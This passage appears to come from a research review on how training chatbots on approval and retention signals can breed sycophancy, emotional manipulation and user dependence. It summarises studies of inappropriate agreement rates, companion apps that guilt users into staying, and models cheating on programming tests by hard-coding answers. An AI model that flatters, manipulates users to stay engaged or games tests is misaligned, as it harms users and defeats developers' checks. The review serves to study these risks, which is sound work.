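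| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one reply was more agreeable than the other, people chose it 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. In the earlier example of flawed business plans, a preference close to 59% made praise nearly universal when the penalty for drift was weak. But many of these users were right, and agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

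The collections differed most when users were wrong. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable reply won 23 percentage points more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, but lost 2 points more often than it won in Community Alignment. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare replies to their own questions, whereas Community Alignment used paid or recruited annotators from five countries to study diverse values. People may be more forgiving of flattery when it concerns their own disputes.

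Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that feedback from the person who asked the question should produce more sycophantic models than feedback from someone else. The Chatbot Arena result is consistent with this but doesn't test it, because the collections also differ in their questions and instructions. If the conjecture is right, training on ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is riskier than training on paid raters' judgements.

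Shapira and colleagues also derived the conditions under which training makes a model more sycophantic. Under weak pressure to score well, agreement with false beliefs increases when agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth scores 3, so that agreement averages 0.3. Let λ be the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that a lower λ means stronger pressure to score well. If the starting model agrees half the time, the optimal trained model agrees 49.6% of the time when λ is 10, but 64% when λ is 1 and 94% when λ is 0.5. A developer who tested only the model trained with λ at 10 would think that training had slightly reduced sycophancy.

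The researchers tested how common such a bias is with factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Training on human ratings can therefore teach a model to correct people as well as to please them, depending on the question.

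Together, the two studies make the results with simulated users more believable, because they show that human ratings and the reward models developers use already have a moderate bias on some questions. However, neither study trained a model on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from real users.

### How Claude's users rate risky conversations

Anthropic has data on how real users rate conversations that might harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) studied what they call disempowerment, in which a user forms false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't truly her own, or acts against her values. A transcript rarely shows whether this has happened, so they mainly measured the potential for it. Examples of this potential include an assistant that confirms a user's belief in a government plot, and a user who regularly asks the assistant to decide whether she is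 a good person.

The researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and found that severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

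Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to the average conversation, and this held for all three kinds of harm. If Anthropic trained directly on these ratings, it might therefore reward replies that put users at risk.

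However, a conversation with the potential for harm may not cause any. A man who asks Claude what to write to his ex-girlfriend, likes the message and sends it may be delegating an important decision, or he may just need help with the writing. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. People who enjoy asking for advice about their lives may simply give a thumbs-up more readily than people trying to fix broken code.

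Some transcripts did show signs of actual harm, and their ratings varied with whether users had noticed it. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or accepted judgements that weren't their own. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the researchers identified many of those cases by the regret that users expressed. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative. Delaying the rating until after the outcome helps only if the user can recognise the harm, and someone who now believes in a plot against him may remain grateful to the chatbot that confirmed it.

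A bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings does not necessarily reach the finished model. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial requests that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each and used the reward model to select among them. Selection did not much change the share of disempowering replies. The reward model did not reproduce users' preference for such replies, so what a developer asks raters to value probably matters, but it did little to protect users from them either.

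### Sycophancy in leading models

Leading models differ widely in how often they agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 of them 3,298 invented messages designed to draw inappropriate agreement through flattery, emotional pressure or similar means. With no other information about the user, the models agreed inappropriately between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time, with some Claude models close to zero. The set included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, but none of the newest models of late 2026. Because the messages were designed to draw agreement, these rates don't measure how often the models agree inappropriately in ordinary use.

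On average, the models agreed inappropriately in 34% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement and in 14% when the user seemed open to it. So the people who most need correction may be the least likely to get it. A model trained for approval would behave this way, but so would a model that had learned ordinary politeness from human writing.

When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller model. A profile of someone else made little difference. Assistants that remember their users might show a similar effect, although real memories are usually less complete than these profiles.

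None of this required any further training, so a user whose assistant has become more flattering over several months can't conclude that it has learned from her thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Models also vary widely in how much they flatter, which counts against the idea that training on human feedback inevitably produces flattery. But companies don't publish enough about their training to explain why some models agree so much more than others.

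### What designers write

A chatbot may also please or pressure users because someone instructed it to. In companion apps, which offer artificial friends and partners, it is hard to tell whether such behavior comes from instructions or training. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then sent a farewell. The researchers repeated this 200 times for each app and classified the replies.

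In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional pressure. Most often, the chatbot implied that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies suggested that leaving would hurt it, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced no such replies.

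De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines taken from the apps. People sent an average of 0.23 more messages after the polite farewell. They sent 3.60 more, and stayed about 80 seconds longer, after the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to tell them. The other four lines had smaller effects.

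People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The hint made them curious, and the more forceful lines made some of them angry enough to answer back. Three quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative line repeated that they wanted to leave. The experiment shows that a chatbot can lengthen conversations without making them more enjoyable, whereas Irvine and colleagues at Chai treated longer conversations as a sign of enjoyment.

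In a separate experiment, participants read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app for good. The most forceful lines raised these ratings, but the hint did not. A company that selected replies for conversation length might therefore favour the hint, and checking retention might not reveal the problem.

None of this shows that training produced the tactics. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether they come from training or from developers' instructions. Some apps also let users create characters, so a user who wrote a jealous boyfriend may have asked for this behaviour. Comparing apps doesn't identify the cause either. Chai, which had openly selected replies for engagement in 2023, used these tactics least among the five, and Meta's model said goodbye too often after training on users' heart reactions. To separate the causes, researchers could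 run the same model with and without its character description, before and after training on user feedback.

Written grading rules can also determine what a model is rewarded for. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from another language model that followed such rules. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write rules favouring each value and its opposite. Some of the rules for supportiveness rewarded validating the user's views and penalised challenging them. Models trained on rules favouring the chosen values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite rules.

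The effect is small, and among rules for 20 randomly chosen values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. But a model can become slightly more sycophantic without learning from any user's approval. A developer who removed thumbs ratings from training but told an automatic judge to reward supportive replies might eliminate only part of the sycophancy.

Training on immediate approval can teach a model to please people instead of helping them. This happened in the simulations, and human ratings contain enough of the same bias to make it a realistic risk, although we don't know how large the risk is in any current product. None of these experiments measured whether people became dependent. Williams and colleagues had no human participants, participants in the shopping study had at most two rounds of questions with a chatbot, and the people who said goodbye to an AI companion had used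 it for only 15 minutes.

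## How a model's reward differs from a brain's

The prediction-error formula for dopamine came from a machine-learning method called temporal-difference learning, and some procedures for training assistants use a version of it. If a model's replies to a request score 0.6 on average, these procedures make a reply that scores 0.7 more likely and one that scores 0.5 less likely.

The equation is the same for brains and models, but it describes only one step of learning, and almost everything around that step is different in a model. So the equation alone doesn't show that a flattering assistant is itself addicted to thumbs-up ratings.

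### What a score does to a model

A hungry person enjoys her food and can plan to get more of it, but training doesn't require a model to register, feel or seek its score. The training procedure uses the score to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its replies. The text the model reads usually doesn't include the score.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Alex Turner, 2022) argues that models trained this way probably won't make reward their main goal. In one of Turner's examples, a machine learns to put trash in a can because someone presses a reward button whenever it succeeds. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the success. Those computations dealt with trash and cans, so the presses don't train the machine to pursue the button. Even if the machine later works out what the button does, Turner expects it to leave the button alone, because pressing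 it could change the machine so that it no longer puts trash away.

Turner uses the example of cocaine to show that a large reward doesn't always shape behaviour. Someone who never tries cocaine gets no reward from it. Some textbook algorithms are proven to find the most rewarding behaviour available, and a person who learned that way would cross the world for cocaine, but the proofs assume far more exploration than any real learner does. Likewise, training can strengthen a manipulative trick in an assistant only if the model sometimes produces it during training. Flattery is easy to strengthen because models already produce some of it.

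A reviewer commenting below Turner's essay agrees that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of this kind of training, but has some sympathy with critics who think the essay goes too far. Turner thinks some people do value reward for its own sake, and in 2022 he hadn't analysed what happens when the training starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and grading, so it may contain computations concerned with scoring well that further training could strengthen. Models also sometimes cheat on programming tests, for example by writing in the expected answers instead of solving the problem. This doesn't settle whether they seek reward, because a model might cheat to get the score or just because training had strengthened that shortcut.

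Users get the same flattery whether a model pursues scores or training has simply strengthened its tendency to flatter. The difference would matter to a developer who tried to reduce flattery by telling the model that nobody will score its replies. That might work in the first case but not in the second.

### Who learns, and from whose experience

*Two notions of a goal*, a December 2025 essay responding to Turner, also points out that a model acts without learning once its training ends, whereas people act and learn at the same time.

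Suppose a developer releases an assistant in January and trains it again in April. A woman who uses it every day has about 90 sessions in which to learn to open it when she is bored, or to leave her first drafts to it, while the assistant's parameters stay the same. It may still adjust to her by storing notes about her, and in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment a short profile of the user was enough to make models more agreeable. She can delete the notes, but doing so would not remove any habit she had formed.

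A user's brain learns only from her own rewards, but the next version of the assistant depends mostly on what other people liked. If she is one of a million people who rate replies, even rating them carefully won't protect her much.

Pooling everyone's reactions can give compulsive users a disproportionate influence. Suppose 98 people each use an assistant 10 times a month, and two people who can't control their use open it 60 times each. Those two make up 2% of the users but 11% of the sessions. A developer who trains on every session therefore gives them more than five times as much weight as one who counts each user once. The developer couldn't detect the problem from the average, which is only 11 sessions a month.

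Models also have no equivalent of satiety. A rat with a full stomach stops pressing a lever for food, but a reward model gives a flattering reply the same score the millionth time as the first. As the assistant's average score rises, good replies exceed it by less and the training updates shrink, much as the monkeys' dopamine response to expected juice did. This differs from tolerance because the score for flattery hasn't fallen and the assistant doesn't need more flattery to earn it. When the scoring stops, the assistant keeps replying as before, with nothing like withdrawal. Any limit on flattery has to come from elsewhere, such as the penalty for drift, a score for honesty, or users who tire of praise and stop approving of it.

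Addiction research on craving may therefore help us predict how a user would respond to a flattering assistant. To judge whether a developer is likely to offer one, it helps to look at the training signal.

### Dependence as a by-product or a target

The horizon of the signal determines whether training produces dependence by accident or selects for it. Suppose an assistant can reply in three styles. X is flattering, Y is affectionate and hints at something it will tell the user tomorrow, and Z is plain and accurate. All the figures are invented:

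| Style | Approval | Chance of return | Later cost to the user | Approval minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Z | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.62 |

Training on approval favours X, training on return favours Y, and only a signal that subtracts the later cost favours Z. Suppose the model starts out using each style a third of the time and the drift penalty λ is 0.1. Under the earlier formula for the best-scoring model, the model then uses Y 30% of the time after training on approval and 58% of the time after training on return.

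In this example, training on approval makes Y, the habit-forming style, slightly rarer. If Y's approval were 0.72, training on approval would favour it, but dependence would be a by-product of a style that people like immediately. Training on whether users return would favour Y even if its approval fell to 0.40. Because the score comes from users returning, the habit becomes part of what training selects for.

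Z wins by only 0.02, so the result depends on measuring the costs accurately. If the developer recorded only half of each later cost, X would beat Z, 0.65 to 0.62. Y would still come last, at 0.45.

When the score covers a single reply, a model gets no reward for creating a habit, because the score doesn't include the user's later visits. The model can still raise its score by changing the user's mind before she rates the reply. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that people rate a reply after it has affected them. Training can therefore reward flattery, an air of authority or leaving out inconvenient information.

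### How a longer horizon can come back in

Keeping the horizon short is harder than it sounds. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that could improve their scores by changing their users. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can do better by improving its predictions or by making its readers more predictable. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would learn to exploit it, given enough training.

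In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises its reward on the next step by 1. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that never does gets −0.5, so cooperating is better in the long run. But a learner that counts only its present reward should never cooperate, because the benefit always comes on the next step. The chatbot equivalent of cooperating would be a reply that pleases the user slightly less today but makes her keener tomorrow.

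Simple learners that counted only the present reward almost never cooperated, as expected. Krueger and colleagues then trained many of them in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large groups often ended up cooperating, even though the rewards hadn't changed. Learners that happened to cooperate were getting more reward when the comparison came, so they were more likely to be copied. One common algorithm, Q-learning, kept cooperating in three of five runs without any such selection. It tended to repeat its last action, so it often cooperated just when its earlier cooperation was raising its reward.

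The researchers also simulated a news service. Adding selection between recommenders improved the recommenders' predictions but changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. The researchers had built these shifts in interest into the simulation, so it can't show how easily real readers' interests change.

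A/B tests between finished models can have the same effect, by favouring a model that happens to use style Y more, even if the developer trained it only on approval. This selection is weaker than in the experiments, where the copying was repeated many times.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited the next. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the more realistic news simulation. A developer could try something similar by giving each user a different candidate model every day, so that a model that created a habit would raise the other models' return rates as well as its own. Given the simulation result, this might not work either.

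A developer can also bring back a longer horizon by choosing a signal that predicts whether users return, even though each score still arrives seconds after the reply. Suppose users give hearts when they feel close to the assistant, so style Y gets them on 2 in 1,000 replies and the other styles on 1 in 1,000. Style X gets more thumbs-up than Y but brings back fewer people, so hearts predict return and thumbs-up don't. A developer who chooses the reaction that best predicts return will train on hearts and get style Y. Meta partly did this with Love reactions, although its assistant then said goodbye too often.

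*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a more systematic version of this method for a recommendation service. The researchers trained a model to predict people's later use from one day of their behaviour, then used it to screen possible short-term rewards. Saving items and exploring a subject in depth were among the best predictors of retention, while heavy but shallow browsing was often misleading. Saving an item suggests that the person found it useful, so choosing rewards this way may sometimes serve users better than counting clicks.

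### When a longer horizon helps or hurts

Two examples from Carroll and colleagues show that lengthening the horizon can make a system's influence on people worse or better. In one, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first piece of conspiracy content earns −100 because he dislikes it, but it changes him so that he values each further piece at 100. The total reward is therefore −100 after one piece, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that maximizes reward over three steps has a reason to start showing him this content, while one that maximizes it over a single step does not. The other example is clickbait, which earns a click today but loses the reader's trust later. A system with a longer horizon would avoid it, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

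They also prove a more general result for a simple case in which the change in the user is permanent. If a user yields more reward per step once changed than she could if left unchanged, then changing her always yields more total reward over a long enough horizon.

Suppose users open an assistant on 50% of days without a habit and on 60% with one. The replies that create the habit irritate users at first, so the developer loses three visits per user. The habit makes up for that loss after 30 days, so those replies would reduce visits in a one-week test but increase them in a two-month test. Now suppose dependent users burn out and quit after 90 days. Each would make about 51 visits in a year, compared with about 180 for a user without the habit, so the replies would also reduce visits in a one-year test. But if dependent users don't quit, a longer test only strengthens the case for making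 people dependent.

Asking users for their opinion later doesn't fully solve this problem, because the assistant may have changed that opinion. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries will satisfy her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She ends up truly content with a bad diet, which would have horrified her earlier self. The "later cost" in the table above therefore depends on whether we judge it by the user's earlier or later opinions.

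The researchers compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts and find serious problems with all of them. One rule allows an assistant to influence a person only if every version of that person would be at least as well off, in their own view, as with an assistant that did nothing. That would protect the earlier Alice, but in some cases only an assistant that does nothing can satisfy the rule. People help friends whose wishes change even though they haven't solved this problem, so developers may not need a perfect rule either.

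### Does retention reward good products?

Engagement can mislead a developer even if users' preferences never change. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or he may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. In their model, a person has an impulsive side, which moves on to the next item whenever the last one was tempting, and a reflective side, which decides whether to visit at all. The reflective side can end a visit only when the impulsive side isn't tempted. The model treats its judgement as the person's real interest, and gives two formulas:

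Items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here q is the chance, after each item, that the person still has something to gain from another. While she does, each item is worth v to her. W is what she could have gained elsewhere in the same time. The chance that an item tempts her into one more, p, is what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. With q at 0.8, v at 2 and W at 1, the results are:

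| Moreishness (p) | Items consumed per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that judged itself by session length would keep increasing moreishness until its users gained nothing from their visits. Beyond that point, they would suddenly quit. The platform in this model is trying to benefit its users and errs only because it treats long sessions as proof of value. Long sessions sometimes do reflect value, since people also stay longer when they have more to gain. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement does little harm if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable. They also point out that moreishness is not full addiction, because their model leaves out the lasting effects of past use that Becker and Murphy describe.

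Some chatbot messages may be moreish in this sense. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. They also lasted longer after a chatbot misrepresented its sentience. People already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to receive such messages. But a reward model that had learned to predict conversation length would probably give higher scores to these messages whether or not they caused the longer conversations.

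Return visits should be better evidence of value than long sessions, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model the user's reflective side decides whether to visit. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the product is probably moreish but not very valuable. OpenAI similarly argues that people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want it to do more for them and will subscribe, so the company's goals align with theirs.

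*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), written after a workshop with people from the industry, includes some evidence for this view from social media companies. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality controls, including those against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before launch, and a test that short would probably have led them to the wrong conclusion in both cases.

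In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) estimate value from the timing of people's visits. They assume that impulsive pleasure briefly raises the chance that someone returns, and that real value raises it for much longer. They prove that, if this is true, the timing of visits can reveal how much each contributes. In simulations, recommendations based on estimated value served users much better than those based on engagement. But they explicitly leave long-term addictive behaviour out of their model, which is a serious limitation here because the method could count a lasting compulsion as lasting value.

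Other work on recommendation systems shows why it is hard to interpret a user's return. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that people may come back out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that optimising for engagement over 60 days improved podcast recommendations. They also mention that social platforms may want to encourage "habitual engagement" over weeks or months. A system trained on long-term engagement could therefore be rewarded for recommending a podcast worth hearing or for encouraging a habit the listener would rather not have.

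Competition may make retention a better guide. In the mathematical model of *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), creators who compete for engagement can add attention-grabbing tricks until users gain nothing from the content. The paper suggests that such a platform might lose its users in the long run, especially if they have alternatives. An assistant should be easier to leave than a social network, because it can be useful even if a person's friends don't use it. Leaving becomes harder if the assistant has two years of notes about the person's work, or if the person has become attached to its personality.

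Whether selecting for retention protects users depends largely on how a harm affects their later use of the assistant. A traveller who discovers at the airport that her assistant never booked the flight will probably use it less, so selecting for retention discourages false reports. A student whose writing has deteriorated because an assistant writes her essays has more reason to use it next time, so selecting for retention rewards the behaviour that harmed her.

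Companionship may resemble the student's case. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed chatbot users twice, and 439 completed the second survey. People who used chatbots more for companionship at the start also tended to do so later (standardised coefficient 0.49). The study links sustained AI companionship to less interaction with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. Stable differences between people, such as long-standing loneliness, could explain part of this pattern.

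Young adults' accounts of their behaviour in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) suggest that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their use changes over time, may indicate dependence better than session length does. A company that sees people returning more often therefore needs other evidence to tell whether its product has become more useful or harder to do without. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length at first but then falls, the product is probably both valuable and moreish, and the company could keep it while helping people stop sooner.

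## Trials of repeated use

Usage records can't show what repeated conversations do to people, because people choose how much they use an assistant. An experimenter can instead randomly assign people to different assistants and follow them for weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind. It is the closest test so far of the claim that assistants that please people immediately make them dependent later.

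### Five versions of one model

Kirk and colleagues started with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and varied how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, reveals more about itself over time and acts as though it cares about the bond. The researchers controlled this behavior with a steering vector, a list of numbers used to adjust the model's internal calculations. Adding the whole vector produced the warmest version and subtracting it produced the coldest. They made three versions in between by adding half the vector, subtracting half and leaving it out. They preferred steering to written instructions because users can override instructions. In simulated tests, when a user asked for a different style midway, instructed models shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, but a strongly steered model hardly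 changed.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults who resembled the UK population in age, gender and race. Each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, at a fixed wage of £12 an hour. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and gave half of them a model that remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference. About 90% stayed to the end. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions roughly a month later.

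### What changed over the month

Participants rated the model after every conversation, and each Friday they answered questions about their attachment to it. They also said at the start and end of the month how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Rating | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
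|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The relationship-seeking models' advantage in engagement shrank quickly. In the first session, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold models, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. More than half of the narrowing came from ratings of the cold models, which rose by almost 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell only slightly, by about 3 points.

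Sadness at parting rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and rose faster with the more relationship-seeking ones. Most of that rise came in the last week. The question was whether people felt sad that their conversations were finished "this week", but in the last week they were finished for good, so the increase may partly reflect this change in the question's meaning. The change doesn't explain the average difference of 6 points between warm and cold models, since both groups answered the same question on the same days.

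Fading excitement and growing attachment needn't be unhealthy, since they also occur together in good friendships. But Kirk and colleagues point out that people also felt less understood as the month went on, especially with relationship-seeking models, which one wouldn't expect in a deepening friendship.

The relationship-seeking models did not improve people's emotional or social health. The study combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection into two scores. The difference between relationship-seeking and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05, and 0.04 for social health, with a margin of 0.06. These margins rule out all but small average effects in either direction, but rare harm is still possible. If one person in a hundred had worsened by a full standard deviation, the average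 would have dropped by only 0.01.

The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed policy. They were no worse off than people who had only a single session, while the policy group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may have been a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. This conclusion is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of use.

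### Sorting people into four profiles

Averages can't show whether wanting and liking separated in the same person, as Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction would predict. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated two trends for each participant. They used the engaging and likeable ratings to measure liking and the weekly sadness ratings to measure wanting, then sorted people by whether each trend went up or down. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the shares we would expect if the two trends were unrelated:

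| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants | Expected share if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 45.2% | 40% |
| Down | Down | 18.1% | 13% |
| Up | Down | 13.8% | 19% |
| Down | Up | 23.0% | 28% |

Kirk and colleagues interpret rising wanting with falling liking as a sign that dependency is forming. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of how many people start to become dependent after talking to an AI for a month. The main analysis counts only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell from 70 to 69 while her sadness, the measure of wanting, rose from 20 to 21 is in this group. Each person gave at most four weekly sadness ratings, so a few noisy answers can easily reverse a small trend. The statistical method also pulls each person's trend towards the average, and because sadness rose on average, people with no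 clear trend of their own mostly counted as wanting more.

The group is also smaller than the 28% we would expect if liking and wanting were unrelated, and for most people in the trial the two changed in the same direction.

The differences between the randomly assigned groups are better evidence, because noise should affect every group about equally. Kirk and colleagues report these differences as a number needed to harm, a medical statistic that gives how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected. It is 1 divided by the difference in risk. For relationship-seeking models compared with relationship-avoiding ones, it was 23, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The published odds ratio corresponds to about 25% of people with relationship-seeking models and 21% of those with relationship-avoiding ones having the dependency profile. The number was also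 23 for emotional conversations compared with policy debates. For people who had both a relationship-seeking model and emotional conversations, compared with those who had neither, it was 11, or roughly 27% against 18%.

The combined result is fairly convincing statistically (p = 0.002). The result for warm models alone is weaker (p = 0.025), and it comes from a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. The more usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05.

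The difference between warm and cold models may also have a less worrying explanation, which is that the novelty of warm models wears off. Sadness rose with both, while liking tended to fall for warm models and rise for cold ones. Someone who enjoys a chatty model at first, finds it a little less novel by the third week and is sorry when the study ends would have the dependency profile. In the number needed to harm, "harm" means having this profile, and the trial found no accompanying loss of wellbeing from the warm models.

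### Would people have come back unpaid?

Sadness at parting isn't quite what Robinson and Berridge mean by wanting, since people are often sad at the end of a holiday without craving another one the next morning. The question about future AI companionship is closer to wanting. Answers to it are some evidence of increased demand, because warm models had no clear effect on them a month after a single session. But a person who has learned that a warm chatbot is pleasant company may reasonably plan to talk to one again.

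The trial couldn't measure wanting directly because participants were paid to talk to the model on a fixed schedule. They had no chance to use it on impulse or after deciding not to.

The trial included one test of behaviour. At the end, researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either leave or stay to say goodbye to the AI. Staying took extra time for no extra pay. Overall, 44% stayed, and this share did not differ significantly between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models. Moderately warm models received the most goodbyes, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest one, and 16% of them felt more negative about it afterwards.

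People were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session. This could be a sign of attachment, but it could also be politeness, since most people take more care to say goodbye to someone they have known for a month than to someone they met that day.

### Moderate warmth and the link to training

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at the half dose of warmth, and the warmest model put some people off. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with addictions, in which a larger dose typically means stronger dependence.

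Despite this limit, training a model on users' ratings could lead a developer to roughly the most habit-forming version without anyone measuring habits. The developer would have no reason to go beyond the most appealing dose, and in this trial people also became most attached at that dose.

Commercial models seem to have been moving in that direction. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the replies from 1 to 10 for how relationship-seeking they were. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model matched Llama steered at a dose of 0.28, a little over halfway from no steering to the dose of 0.5 that people liked most. The trend doesn't show why scores rose. Companies may have trained on users' ratings, or decided that a friendlier assistant would sell better.

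The trial did not train models on approval, so its link to training signals is an inference. Kirk and colleagues argue that developers typically collect preferences from single interactions, when relationship-seeking models have their greatest advantage. Their data partly support this, since a first-session rating overstated the later advantage by about 7 points. But people still found these models more engaging in the twentieth session, so training on ratings from the fourth week would also have favoured them, though less strongly. At the same rate of decline, the gap would have taken about twelve more sessions to disappear, but nobody knows whether it would have kept closing.

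Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest, though this range was somewhat wider than the trial's. Some participants may therefore have been responding to agreement rather than warmth. Training on approval could increase both, so this doesn't count against the claim, but a developer who wanted to reduce attachment would need to know which one to remove.

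Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, make a similar inference about mental health. They argue that a vulnerable user and a chatbot that has learned to please raters can strengthen each other's beliefs. In their simulations, one copy of a language model played a paranoid user and another played the chatbot, and each one's paranoia increased the other's. However, the researchers had told the chatbot what personality to adopt, so the simulations don't test the effect of training either.

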